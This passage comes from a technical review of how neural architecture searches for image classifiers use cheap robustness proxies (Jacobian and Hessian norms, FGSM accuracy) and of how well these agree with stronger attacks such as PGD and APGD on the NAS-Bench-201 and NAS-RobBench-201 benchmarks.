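Robustness therefore influences only the choice of architecture, while the weights are trained on clean images. Yue and colleagues instead train the weights on FGSM images and choose the architecture by its loss on clean images.

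For L2 attacks, Hosseini and colleagues derive the sum of the L2 norms of the Jacobian's rows but call it the Frobenius norm. The sum lies between ‖J‖_F and √C‖J‖_F, where C is the number of classes, so with ten classes it can be up to 3.2 times the Frobenius norm. They use the random-projection method of Hoffman and colleagues, which estimates the squared Frobenius norm, not quite the quantity they derived.

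Their second measure is a certified bound, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Computing the largest such distance is infeasible for a network of realistic size, so they compute a lower bound on it. To do this, they find linear upper and lower limits for each operation. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and for inputs u between −1 and 2, its output lies between 2u/3 and 2(u + 1)/3. Combining these limits block by block gives limits for the whole network. They multiply each block's limits by its architecture weight, so the result varies smoothly with α and gradient descent can improve it.

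A certified bound covers every image within the given distance of x, even where the network curves, whereas the Jacobian describes the network only at x. However, the certified search took longer. On CIFAR-10 it took 4 GPU days, while Hosseini and colleagues report 1.0 GPU days for the Jacobian search in one place and 0.4 in another. On MNIST the certified search took 1 GPU day and the Jacobian search took 0.2.

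The certified search's extra computation gained little when they certified the final architectures. On CIFAR-10, the average certified L∞ distance was 0.0049 for the architecture from the certified search and 0.0048 for the one from the Jacobian search. The best of the competing searches reached 0.0040. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the largest of these distances is only about 1.2/255, far below the usual budget of 8/255.

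Directly optimising a robustness measure does not guarantee a robust architecture, although Hosseini and colleagues also argue that it does. During the search, both measures are computed on a blend of all the operations, using its current weights. The final network keeps only some of those operations and trains new weights, so a certificate for the blend does not carry over to it.

### Curvature in AdvRush

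*AdvRush* (Mok, Na et al., 2021) penalises curvature instead of slope. It uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, which determines the second-order term that FGSM omits. The largest eigenvalue of H, λ_max, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply.

They justify the penalty with a theorem by Zhao and colleagues that the highest loss an attack can reach rises and falls with λ_max. The theorem assumes that the clean loss is constant, that a second-order approximation is accurate, and that the loss gradient points almost exactly along the direction of greatest curvature. It also compares different weights for a single architecture, along a path from standard to adversarial training. An architecture search compares networks whose clean losses and gradients differ, so the theorem motivates the penalty but does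 not establish that λ_max ranks architectures correctly.

For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries. Mok and colleagues avoid computing it in four steps:

1. Replace λ_max with the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F, the square root of the sum of all squared eigenvalues, which is at least as large.
2. Write ‖H‖_F² as the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z. (Their formula leaves out the squares, without which it is not exact.)
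3. Approximate Hz by the change in the gradient over a short distance h: Hz ≈ (∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x))/h.
4. Replace the many random vectors with one direction in which they expect high curvature, the FGSM direction scaled to length 1: z* = sign(∇ₓL(x)) / ‖sign(∇ₓL(x))‖.

The penalty that the search adds to the validation loss is then

γ · ‖∇ₓL(x + hz*) − ∇ₓL(x)‖, with h = 1.5 and γ = 0.01.

Computing the penalty takes two gradients per image. On CIFAR-10 the sign vector has a length of about 55, so a step of 1.5 along z* changes each colour value by 0.027. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, that is about 7/255, close to the usual attack budget. The penalty therefore measures how much the gradient at the clean image differs from the gradient near the FGSM image, which FGSM assumes are equal.

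However, the curvature penalty is zero when the loss rises steeply in a straight line, because the gradient is the same at both points, even though a small perturbation raises the loss a great deal. The Jacobian norm would usually be large for such a network. A network can also have a small Jacobian norm at x but a sharp bend in its loss nearby, which only the curvature penalty would measure.

The search runs for 60 epochs (passes through the training data). The first 50 are ordinary DARTS and only the last ten include the penalty, because the loss around an image contains no useful information while the supernet's weights are still close to random. The penalty's strength, γ, has to suit the scale of the validation loss. When Mok and colleagues set γ to ten times its default, the validation loss exploded during the search, and the resulting architecture had 83.0% clean accuracy after adversarial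 training, compared with 87.3% at the default. Doubling the default gave 83.2%. They consider the method not too sensitive to γ as long as it is small, but these figures suggest that clean accuracy, at least, depends on γ or varies a lot between searches.

### What the norms leave out

Take a linear classifier with two inputs and two classes, A and B:

z_A = 3x₁ − x₂ and z_B = x₁ + x₂.

For the image x = (0.8, 0.3), the logits are 2.1 and 1.1, so the classifier correctly chooses A with a gap of m = 1. Multiplying both logits by 10 leaves the larger one larger for every possible image. Not a single decision changes, and no attack within any budget succeeds on one classifier without also succeeding on the other. The scores nevertheless change as follows:

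| Quantity at x | Original | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the logits, m | 1 | 10 |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 3.46 | 34.6 |
| L1 norm of the loss gradient | 1.08 | 0.0018 |
| Frobenius norm of the loss Hessian | 1.57 | 0.036 |
| L∞ distance to the nearest wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second classifier looks ten times worse by its Jacobian norm but much better by its loss gradient and Hessian. This is because it is now so confident about this image that the loss is almost flat nearby. For an image exactly on the boundary between the classes, the Hessian norm would instead grow a hundredfold.

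The last row of the table gives the linear distance estimate m / ‖∇ₓm‖₁, the gap divided by the L1 norm of its gradient. The estimate is exact for this classifier. Here ∇ₓm = J_A − J_B = (2, −2), so the distance is 1/4, and moving the image to (0.55, 0.55) brings both logits to 1.1. Multiplying the logits by 10 doesn't change the estimate, because the gap and its gradient grow by the same factor. For an L2 budget, the Euclidean norm replaces the L1 norm and the distance is 1/2.83, or 0.35.

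With more than two classes, the distance for a linear classifier is the smallest value of

(z_y − zⱼ) / ‖J_y − Jⱼ‖_q

over all wrong classes j, where y is the correct class. The class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest. A gap of 2 with a gradient norm of 4 gives a distance of 0.5, whereas a gap of 3 with a gradient norm of 10 gives only 0.3.

The formula depends on differences between the Jacobian's rows, whereas the Jacobian norm depends on the rows themselves. Adding 5x₁ to both logits in the example changes neither the decisions nor the probabilities, but it raises the Frobenius norm from 3.46 to 10.1. A small Jacobian norm therefore indicates robustness only when the gap is large relative to the norm.

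Searches usually combine the norm with the clean validation loss, which limits how far the logits can shrink. How well this works depends on γ, the weight on the norm. In the example, the original classifier has a cross-entropy loss of 0.31 and a squared Frobenius norm of 12. Dividing its logits by 10 changes these to 0.64 and 0.12. With γ = 0.01, the original classifier has the lower total, 0.43 compared with 0.65. With γ = 1, the value that Sun and colleagues use, the totals are 12.3 and 0.76, so the classifier with the smaller logits scores better even though both make the same decisions.

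Hoffman and colleagues found a related effect in a real network. They trained it with defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, here 100, before turning them into probabilities. The network appeared robust to FGSM and PGD when they attacked it at a temperature of 1, but proved fragile at 100. They attribute the difference to numerical precision. When the network is very confident, the loss gradient can round to zero, which leaves FGSM without a sign to follow.

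The Jacobian norm also depends on how a network was trained. Hoffman and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 architecture in several ways:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Frobenius norm of the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 76.8% | 115 |
| Weight decay | 77.8% | 29 |
| Dropout | 80.7% | 184 |
| Jacobian penalty | 75.4% | 4.0 |

Weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The Jacobian norm differs by a factor of six between these two common settings, even with the same architecture. A ranking by Jacobian norm can therefore reflect architecture only if every candidate is trained the same way, as in the NAS-Bench-201 collection, whose networks Jung and colleagues tested with adversarial attacks.

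There is good evidence that reducing the Jacobian norm makes a given network more robust. On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty of Hoffman and colleagues cut the norm from 33 to 1.1 without reducing clean accuracy, and the network resisted both PGD and CW better. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped against CW, but the results under PGD were mixed when they combined it with adversarial training. These experiments changed the weights of a fixed architecture, so they do not show that the architecture with the smallest norm is the most robust. Sun and colleagues found in their searches that the lowest Jacobian value did not mean the highest robustness.

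### How long the searches take

Once a network is trained, its Jacobian norm is fast to compute. Estimating the norm with one random direction takes one forward and one backward pass per image, one forward pass fewer than FGSM. Computing the exact Jacobian takes 11 passes per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 15 for PGD-7, but 1,001 on ImageNet.

A differentiable search also needs the gradient of the norm with respect to α. The norm is computed from derivatives, so its gradient involves second derivatives, and the program has to differentiate through the backward pass as well as the forward pass. An FGSM objective avoids this because it is an ordinary loss on an attacked image that the program treats as fixed.

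Sun and colleagues timed eight search methods with each objective on a single GPU. The times are in GPU days:

| Search method | FGSM | PGD | Jacobian | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 0.6 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 |
| PC-DARTS | 0.61 | 1.32 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| NASP | 0.17 | 0.73 | 1 | 3.5 |
| SmoothDARTS | 0.83 | 1.88 | 2.15 | 5.15 |
| FairDARTS | 0.81 | 1.5 | 1.42 | 4.7 |
| Random search | 1.15 | 1.27 | 1.10 | 1.20 |
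| Differential evolution | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Random search with a supernet | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Among the first five methods, which are differentiable, the Jacobian objective was faster than FGSM only with PC-DARTS, a variant that saves computation by searching on a subset of each layer's channels. With the other four, it took between 1.7 and 6 times as long as FGSM. With NASP and SmoothDARTS, it was slower than PGD, the attack whose computation a proxy is supposed to avoid. The Hessian objective was slower than PGD with three of the five methods, and it took more than six times as long as FGSM with SmoothDARTS.

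Small differences in the table mean little. Sun and colleagues also ran searches on images they had altered beforehand by decoding and resizing them with different software. This requires no attack, but with DARTS the search took 0.7 GPU days, longer than the search with FGSM.

The last three methods score candidates one at a time and need only the value of the norm. The Jacobian objective was the fastest or joint fastest of the four objectives with all three methods, but it saved little time. Differential evolution, which creates new candidates by combining existing ones, took 11 GPU days with the Jacobian objective and 13 with PGD. It also took 11 with images altered in advance, so adversarially training the candidates takes nearly all of the time, and even a score that took no time to compute would hardly shorten the search.

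The saving is also small with a supernet. Using the Jacobian instead of PGD reduced the last search in the table from 0.7 to 0.55 GPU days, or by about 13 seconds for each of the thousand architectures that the program scores. The saving would matter more in a search that scored many thousands of candidates with one supernet, or that started from already trained networks.

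## Rank agreement among networks trained on clean images

Jung and colleagues attacked every distinct architecture in NAS-Bench-201, so their results show how well scores that take little compute agree with accuracy under stronger attacks across a complete search space. The results also show the best accuracy any architecture reaches under each attack.

### The networks and the attacks

All networks in NAS-Bench-201 have the same outer structure and differ only in the cell. A cell has six edges, and each edge holds one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, 3×3 average pooling, a skip connection that passes the signal on unchanged, or "zero", which removes the edge. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Skips and removed edges make many of them equivalent, which leaves 6,466 distinct architectures.

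Each architecture had 200 epochs of standard training on each of three image collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (120 ImageNet classes, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels). Jung and colleagues took one trained network for each combination, 19,398 in all, and ran four L∞ attacks:

| Attack | Setting | Budgets, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 step | 0.1, 0.5, every whole number from 1 to 8, and 255 |
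| PGD | 40 steps | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| APGD | 100 steps of adaptive size | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries, no gradients | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 |

APGD and Square Attack are parts of AutoAttack, but the dataset has no results for the full ensemble, and none for CW or MI-FGSM. It has only one trained network per architecture and image collection, so the random starting weights also affect the rankings. Two architectures a few tenths of a point apart might swap places after retraining.

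Researchers disagree about whether the networks in such a benchmark should be trained on clean images. Valentim and colleagues see the dataset as a step towards a standard way to assess candidates, and they argue that adversarial training makes it hard to isolate what the architecture contributes. *HERCULES* (2026), a survey of architecture search, recommends an adversarially trained version of the same search space as the common framework for future work.

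### Agreement between attacks

Jung and colleagues computed Kendall's τ for every pair of attacks and budgets. Rankings were more similar across budgets for the same attack than across different attacks. They concluded that different architectures are susceptible to different attacks.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, give Spearman's ρ for three of the dataset's rankings on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255:

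| | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 1 | 0.891 | 0.322 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.891 | 1 | 0.487 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.322 | 0.487 | 1 |

At this budget, the FGSM ranking is much closer to the ranking by clean accuracy than to the ranking under PGD. (Among adversarially trained networks from the same space, FGSM and PGD agree almost perfectly, with a ρ of 0.998.)

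The link with clean accuracy does not fully explain why FGSM agrees with PGD at all. A partial correlation measures how well two rankings agree after removing what a third ranking predicts about both. For FGSM and PGD, with clean accuracy removed, it is

(0.487 − 0.891 × 0.322) / √((1 − 0.891²)(1 − 0.322²)) ≈ 0.47,

almost as high as before. So FGSM accuracy contains some information about the PGD ranking that clean accuracy lacks. The same calculation for clean accuracy and PGD, with FGSM removed, gives −0.28. Among architectures with similar FGSM accuracy, those with higher clean accuracy therefore tend to rank lower under PGD.

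The PGD ranking also differs between datasets. The FGSM rankings on the three datasets correlate positively, but for the multi-step attacks these correlations are close to zero or negative. An architecture that ranks well under PGD on CIFAR-10 may therefore have no advantage on CIFAR-100. Either an architecture's susceptibility to strong attacks depends on the training images, or the rankings under these attacks are mostly noise.

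### When almost every accuracy is zero

Noise is a serious possibility because networks with standard training lose nearly all their accuracy at budgets well below 8/255. One architecture in the dataset has these accuracies under PGD on CIFAR-10:

| Budget, in units of 1/255 | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 85.6% |
| 0.1 | 81.2% |
| 0.5 | 58.2% |
| 1 | 29.5% |
| 2 | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.2% |
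| 4 | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy of 0.2% is about 20 correct images. A second network that classified 25 correctly would rank higher, but the 5-image gap is smaller than its standard error of about 7 images. At 4/255, no correctly classified images remain to compare.

This floor effect lowers rank agreement even when the proxy makes no mistakes. Suppose that 80% of the networks have a PGD accuracy of exactly zero. Then 64% of all pairs are ties under PGD. A proxy that ordered every other pair correctly would have a Kendall's τ of only 0.36, because τ divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's ρ gives tied candidates their average rank. If a share z of a large set of networks is at zero and the proxy has no ties, ρ cannot exceed

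√(1 − z³),

which is 0.70 for z = 0.8 and 0.50 for z = 0.91. A ρ of 0.487 at 8/255 could therefore mean that FGSM and PGD disagree about which networks are robust, or that roughly nine networks in ten have no accuracy left under PGD. The correlation alone does not distinguish between the two.

A ranking at a large attack budget can also favour networks with poor clean accuracy. In one cell of the search space, zero operations cut every path from input to output, so a network built from it predicts the same class for every image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore stays at about 10% under any attack. At 8/255 it would rank above every network that PGD had pushed below 10%.

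By contrast, the network in the table above loses only 4.4 points at 0.1/255. Budgets around 1/255 separate the architectures better, so a comparison of proxies should give the most weight to results at those budgets.

Averaging over many budgets only partly solves the problem. Jung and colleagues looked at the 408 architectures that have exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolutions, which all have the same number of parameters. Their mean accuracy over all attacks and budgets ranged from 21% to 40%, so the arrangement of the operations strongly affects accuracy. But at budgets where PGD and APGD reduce the accuracy of all these networks to about zero, those attacks add nothing to the differences between them. Differences in the mean therefore come mainly from FGSM, Square Attack and the smallest budgets, which makes the mean a poor measure of resistance to strong attacks.

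### Jacobian and Hessian scores

The dataset includes the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian and, for CIFAR-10 only, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image. Jung and colleagues computed each score on trained networks and ones with random weights, using both training and test images.

The Jacobian of a trained network describes the function that will be attacked. Using a randomly initialised network avoids training, but its Jacobian describes a function that training will change. It can therefore predict robustness only to the extent that the architecture affects both the initial and the trained function.

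The Jacobian norm agreed well with the ranking under FGSM, and with the rankings under the other attacks at small ε. The agreement broke down at larger ε, most of all for APGD. The Hessian score behaved similarly. Jung and colleagues call the scores training-free, which is true only of the scores for random networks. They describe this pattern for trained and random networks together, so it should not be taken as a finding about trained networks alone.

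Curvature in the loss would produce this pattern in trained networks. The Jacobian norm and FGSM both rely on the slope at the original image, which predicts the loss less accurately at larger perturbation budgets. APGD recomputes the gradient up to 100 times, so it can adjust as the slope changes.

The floor effect would also produce this result. At a budget of 1/255, architectures chosen for high clean accuracy keep about 40% accuracy under PGD but only about 18% under APGD. APGD accuracies therefore reach zero at smaller budgets, so the APGD ranking becomes uninformative before the PGD ranking does.

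However, the floor effect is probably only part of the explanation. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) compared 15 scores, including these two, with the accuracies in the dataset. Agreement fell from FGSM to PGD to APGD, but stayed steady across budgets within each attack. If ties at zero were the only cause, agreement would also fall as the budget grew. At 1/255 on CIFAR-10, where most accuracies should be well above zero, a regression on all 15 scores still predicted FGSM accuracy better than PGD accuracy (R² of 0.88 and 0.65). On ImageNet16-120, however, it predicted PGD accuracy better.

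Clean accuracy may account for some of the good agreement with FGSM accuracy. The two accuracies rank the architectures similarly, so any score that predicts clean accuracy will also correlate with FGSM accuracy, whether or not it measures robustness. For the Jacobian norm, this could be tested by computing its partial correlation with FGSM accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy.

Minimising the Jacobian norm helps a search only if small norms go with high robust accuracy. Lukasik and colleagues report absolute values of τ, which do not show the direction of the correlation. The values would be just as high if large norms went with high accuracy, and a search that minimised the norm would then pick the wrong architectures.

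### Searches guided by FGSM accuracy

With every accuracy already on file, a program can run a search by looking up each candidate's score instead of training and attacking it. Jung and colleagues tested four search methods on CIFAR-10, using either clean accuracy or FGSM accuracy at 1/255 as the search objective:

- Random search draws architectures at random and keeps the best.
- Local search moves from an architecture to a better neighbour, one with a single changed operation, until no neighbour is better.
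- Regularised evolution mutates good architectures and discards the oldest.
- BANANAS trains a model to predict scores and tests the candidates that look most promising.

The table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, of the architectures found in 100 runs, with all attacks at 1/255. The last row gives the highest accuracy that any architecture in the space reaches in each column.

| Objective and method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square |
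|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, BANANAS | 94.21 | 64.25 | 41.10 | 18.62 | 68.69 |
| Clean, local search | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 |
| Clean, random search | 94.22 | 63.38 | 40.09 | 17.84 | 68.40 |
| Clean, evolution | 94.53 | 63.30 | 40.23 | 18.11 | 68.92 |
| FGSM, BANANAS | 93.52 | 66.35 | 45.59 | 20.72 | 68.01 |
| FGSM, local search | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 |
| FGSM, random search | 93.57 | 67.25 | 46.15 | 20.93 | 68.44 |
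| FGSM, evolution | 93.77 | 68.82 | 47.99 | 22.59 | 69.20 |
| Best in the space | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 |

With all four methods, searching on FGSM accuracy instead of clean accuracy raised accuracy under all three white-box attacks. PGD accuracy rose by 4.5 to 7.8 points and APGD accuracy by 2.1 to 4.5, while clean accuracy fell by less than one point. This is a good tradeoff for someone who plans to use standard training and expects only very small perturbations.

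Choosing architectures by FGSM accuracy gave essentially no added protection against Square Attack, the one attack that does not use gradients. Accuracy under that attack fell with BANANAS and local search and rose with the other two methods, by no more than 0.7 points in any case. These results do not support Jung and colleagues' statement that robustness to all the attacks improved. Accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, fell a little with all four methods.

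The gains also shrink as a share of the possible improvement with stronger attacks. Local search with the FGSM objective closed 97% of the gap between the clean-guided result and the best value under FGSM, 40% of the gap under PGD and 13% under APGD.

The four FGSM-guided searches rank in the same order under FGSM, PGD and APGD, so finding architectures with higher FGSM accuracy helped under the stronger attacks too. But local search came within 0.14 points of the highest FGSM accuracy in the space and was still 10.6 points below the best PGD accuracy and 30.8 points below the best APGD accuracy. A better search algorithm could hardly have closed these gaps, because they come from the limits of FGSM accuracy as an objective.

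PGD is an imperfect reference for these networks. For the architectures from clean-guided local search, accuracy was 22 points lower under APGD than under PGD at the same budget. This means that for at least 22% of the images, APGD found an adversarial example that PGD missed. Both attacks maximise cross-entropy, so the difference must come from how they take their steps. Agreement between FGSM and PGD on these networks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between FGSM and APGD would be.

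### Whether a search could have reached the best APGD accuracy

Each value in the last row of the table is the maximum of its column, so the row does not describe a single architecture. Jung and colleagues identify the architecture with the highest clean accuracy, but not the ones that do best under each attack. The architecture with 54.02% accuracy under APGD may have much lower clean accuracy than the 93.86% that FGSM-guided local search achieved. If so, a search that also had to keep clean accuracy high could not have chosen it.

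No architecture exceeds 58.85% accuracy under PGD, so the architecture with the highest APGD accuracy loses at most 4.8 points between PGD and APGD. Architectures from clean-guided local search lose 22 points, and those from FGSM-guided local search lose 25. The top APGD architecture's accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, is at most 69.24%, no more than 15.2 points above its APGD accuracy. The difference is about 45 points for both sets of local-search architectures.

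Two kinds of network could behave this way. One has high clean accuracy, say 93%, and a steep but almost linear loss. FGSM at 1/255 would reduce its accuracy by at least 24 points, and a hundred adaptive steps would reduce it by at most another 15. The other has modest clean accuracy, say 65%, and outputs that change slowly with the image, so every attack at this budget has a small effect. The second seems more plausible because it requires only a shallow slope, not a steep loss with unusually little curvature. But the table is consistent with any clean accuracy from 54.02% to 94.68%.

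Some gain in robustness is possible with little loss of clean accuracy. The architecture with the highest mean accuracy over all attacks and budgets differs from the one with the highest clean accuracy in only two of its six operations. Some changes to a single operation in the latter architecture also raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. One of them replaces a 3×3 convolution with average pooling, so the extra robustness does not come from extra parameters. These comparisons use the mean over all attacks, though, and do not show how much of the gain remains under APGD.

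The 30.8-point shortfall under APGD is therefore the most accuracy the search could have lost by using the FGSM objective. A fairer benchmark would be the highest APGD accuracy among architectures with at least 93.86% clean accuracy. Finding it requires no new training or attacks, because the dataset already holds both accuracies for every architecture. If that benchmark were close to 23%, FGSM accuracy would have been a nearly ideal objective for networks with high clean accuracy. If it were 40% or more, the search would have missed most of the robustness available to them.

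## Rank agreement among networks trained on adversarial images

Adversarial training largely removes the floor effect that makes PGD rankings of clean-trained networks hard to interpret. A search that uses adversarial training can save computation with FGSM both when it trains the candidates and when it scores them.

### One attack for training, another for scoring

Ning and colleagues tested both savings on 200 randomly drawn architectures, which they scored with the shared weights of a supernet:

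1. They trained a supernet for 400 epochs on PGD-7 images made from 40,000 CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. They scored each of the 200 architectures in it by the average of its clean accuracy and its PGD-7 accuracy. This gave the reference ranking.
3. They scored the same architectures in the same supernet again, with FGSM in place of PGD-7.
4. They trained another supernet on FGSM images and scored the architectures there with FGSM.

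| Attack in training | Attack in scoring | Spearman's ρ with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | FGSM | 0.97 |
| FGSM | FGSM | 0.085 |

With 200 pairs of unrelated ranks, ρ has a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.085 is indistinguishable from no agreement. Both rows use FGSM for scoring, so the attack used in training accounts for nearly all the difference between them. Ning and colleagues attribute the low agreement to gradient masking and conclude that a search can score with FGSM as long as it trains the supernet with a stronger attack. The stronger attack's extra computation is also more manageable in training, which happens only once, than in scoring.

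The paper gives no results for the remaining combination, a supernet trained on FGSM images and scored with PGD-7. If that ranking had agreed with the reference, the FGSM-trained supernet, which takes less compute to train, could have been used with a stronger scoring attack. Otherwise, its weights would have been useless for ranking under any attack.

### The best candidates

Ning and colleagues repeated the comparison between FGSM and PGD-7 scores in all eight of their PGD-trained supernets, which differ in width (the number of channels in the first layer):

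| Channels | τ | ρ | P@5 | P@10 | P@20 | P@50 | P@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.904 | 0.987 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.862 | 0.972 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.859 | 0.973 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 36 | 0.832 | 0.960 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 0.867 | 0.973 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 44 | 0.858 | 0.969 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
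| 54 | 0.835 | 0.959 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 0.830 | 0.958 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

A τ of 0.83 means the two attacks order about 8.5% of all pairs differently, or 1,700 pairs out of 19,900. Some of these disagreements involve the best candidates, as one or two of FGSM's top five are missing from PGD-7's top five in every supernet. This overlap is still far better than chance, which would give a P@5 of 0.025. The P@100 values are higher but less impressive, since a random order would score 0.5.

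The 12-channel supernet has the highest τ and ρ, but one of the lowest P@5 values. However, if the leading architectures differ by only a few tenths of a point, choosing a misranked one reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Why the agreement may be too high

Half of each score is clean accuracy, which is the same whichever attack the search uses. Even if clean, FGSM and PGD-7 accuracy were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the two scores would have a correlation of 0.5 because they share that half.

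Including clean accuracy in both averaged scores does not explain much of the agreement between FGSM and PGD-7. Ning and colleagues also compared scores for 200 architectures from a larger version of the search space, and τ between the two attacks exceeded 0.8 both for the averaged scores and for the attack accuracies alone. The averaging has a larger effect on how well clean accuracy correlates with the scores. Its τ was 0.72 with the averaged FGSM score and 0.67 with the averaged PGD-7 score, but only 0.32 and 0.28 with the attack accuracies alone.

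Differences in network size may also cause some of the agreement. In the 44-channel supernet, the computation per pass varies more than fourfold between architectures, and larger ones tend to score better. If this holds under both attacks, the two rankings will agree on many pairs for that reason alone. Agreement could be lower among architectures of equal size, and that figure would be more relevant to a search with a fixed size limit.

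PGD-7 is also closely related to FGSM, with the same loss and L∞ budget. Ning and colleagues tried distance measures from DeepFool (which repeatedly steps towards a linear estimate of the decision boundary), BIM (iterative FGSM without a random start) and the original CW attack. These measures agreed less well with either FGSM or PGD-7. The norm made some difference too, as DeepFool's L∞ distances had a τ of 0.72 with BIM's L∞ distances and 0.64 with BIM's L2 distances. FGSM's ρ of 0.97 with PGD-7 therefore doesn't establish that it would agree equally well with an attack that uses another loss or norm.

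### Anti-bandit search

Some searches nevertheless train on FGSM images throughout. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Anti-Bandit Neural Architecture Search for Model Defense*, start with nine possible operations on each of 60 edges, which makes 9⁶⁰ possible designs, and discard the weakest operations one by one. They treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program has to try options with unknown payoffs and decide how long to keep testing each. For every operation, the search keeps a running score m and calculates

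lower limit = m − √(2 log N / n) and upper limit = m + √(2 log N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that operation and N is the total number of trials. It then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one operation for each edge at random, favouring those with a low lower limit, which gives rarely tried operations a fair chance.
2. Train the resulting network for one epoch on FGSM images.
3. Measure its validation accuracy a, and change m to 0.3m + 0.7a for each operation it contains.
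4. After three rounds for every operation still available on an edge, discard the one with the lowest upper limit on each edge.

After 132 epochs, one operation is left on each edge. On CIFAR-10, the search took 1.94 hours on one GPU.

Cost is the main reason that Chen and colleagues give for FGSM, since multi-step training would add to the burden of an already very large search space. They also start each attack from a random point δ₀ inside the budget:

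δ = clip(δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀, y))),

where clip returns any value outside ±ε to the nearest limit. The random start varies the training images, so a network cannot prepare only for the corners of the box that plain FGSM reaches.

Chen and colleagues' method of elimination offers some further protection against inaccurate rankings, because removing only the worst option requires a less accurate ranking than picking the best. They accept that early accuracy is a poor guide to which architecture will end up best, but argue that operations which do badly early on rarely recover.

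The final MNIST network's results support random-start FGSM training, at least on an easy task. Chen and colleagues trained the network this way, and at a perturbation budget of 0.3 it had 97.0% accuracy under PGD-40 and 95.7% under PGD-100. An older hand-designed network trained on PGD-40 images had 93.2% and 91.8%.

Ning and colleagues cite anti-bandit search as an example of the practice that their 0.085 result counts against, but the result does not directly test anti-bandit search. They mention no random start in their own FGSM training, and the published anti-bandit algorithm records accuracy "on the validation data" with no attack specified. If that is clean accuracy, FGSM affects the search only through the weights.

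But random starts do not reliably prevent catastrophic overfitting, in which a network keeps its accuracy under FGSM but loses it under PGD. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), random-start FGSM training at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 worked for a PreActResNet-18, but the larger WideResNet-34 overfit catastrophically. If this failure depends on the architecture, an architecture search may be comparing soundly trained networks with ones that have overfit this way, and their FGSM scores would not distinguish them.

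For the final CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues switched to PGD-7 training. Their best version had 58.7% accuracy under PGD-7 and 50.5% under PGD-20, a drop of eight points. Ning and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on PGD-7 images, and its accuracy fell by less than three points between the same attacks. Chen and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 results as the best they obtained, but unstable.

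### NAS-RobBench-201

Training each architecture separately avoids the compromises of shared weights. Wu and colleagues adversarially trained all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, the same architectures that Jung and colleagues had attacked after standard training, and published the results as NAS-RobBench-201. Each architecture had 50 epochs of PGD-7 training at 8/255, with three random seeds on each of three image datasets. The 58,000 runs took about 107,000 GPU hours. Wu and colleagues then measured clean accuracy, accuracy under FGSM and PGD-20 at 3/255 and 8/255, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

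The next table shows how well several scores agree with PGD-20 accuracy after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. All attacks use a budget of 8/255, and the scores after standard training come from Jung and colleagues' dataset.

| Score | Training before scoring | ρ with PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy | Adversarial | 0.998 |
| Clean accuracy | Adversarial | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy | Standard | 0.970 |
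| FGSM accuracy | Standard | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | Standard | 0.382 |

FGSM accuracy is an excellent proxy for robustness among adversarially trained candidates, but so is clean accuracy. Using FGSM instead of PGD-20 also saves very little computation, because most of it goes to training.

The rows for standard training are more useful to a search that cannot train every candidate adversarially. In this space, the FGSM accuracy of clean-trained networks at 8/255 predicts the PGD-20 ranking less well than their clean accuracy does. Their PGD accuracy is a much worse predictor still, as expected when nearly all the accuracies are close to zero. FGSM accuracy does add some information to clean accuracy, though. Given that the two rankings have a correlation of 0.891, the best weighted combination of them would have a correlation of about 0.98 with the PGD-20 ranking.

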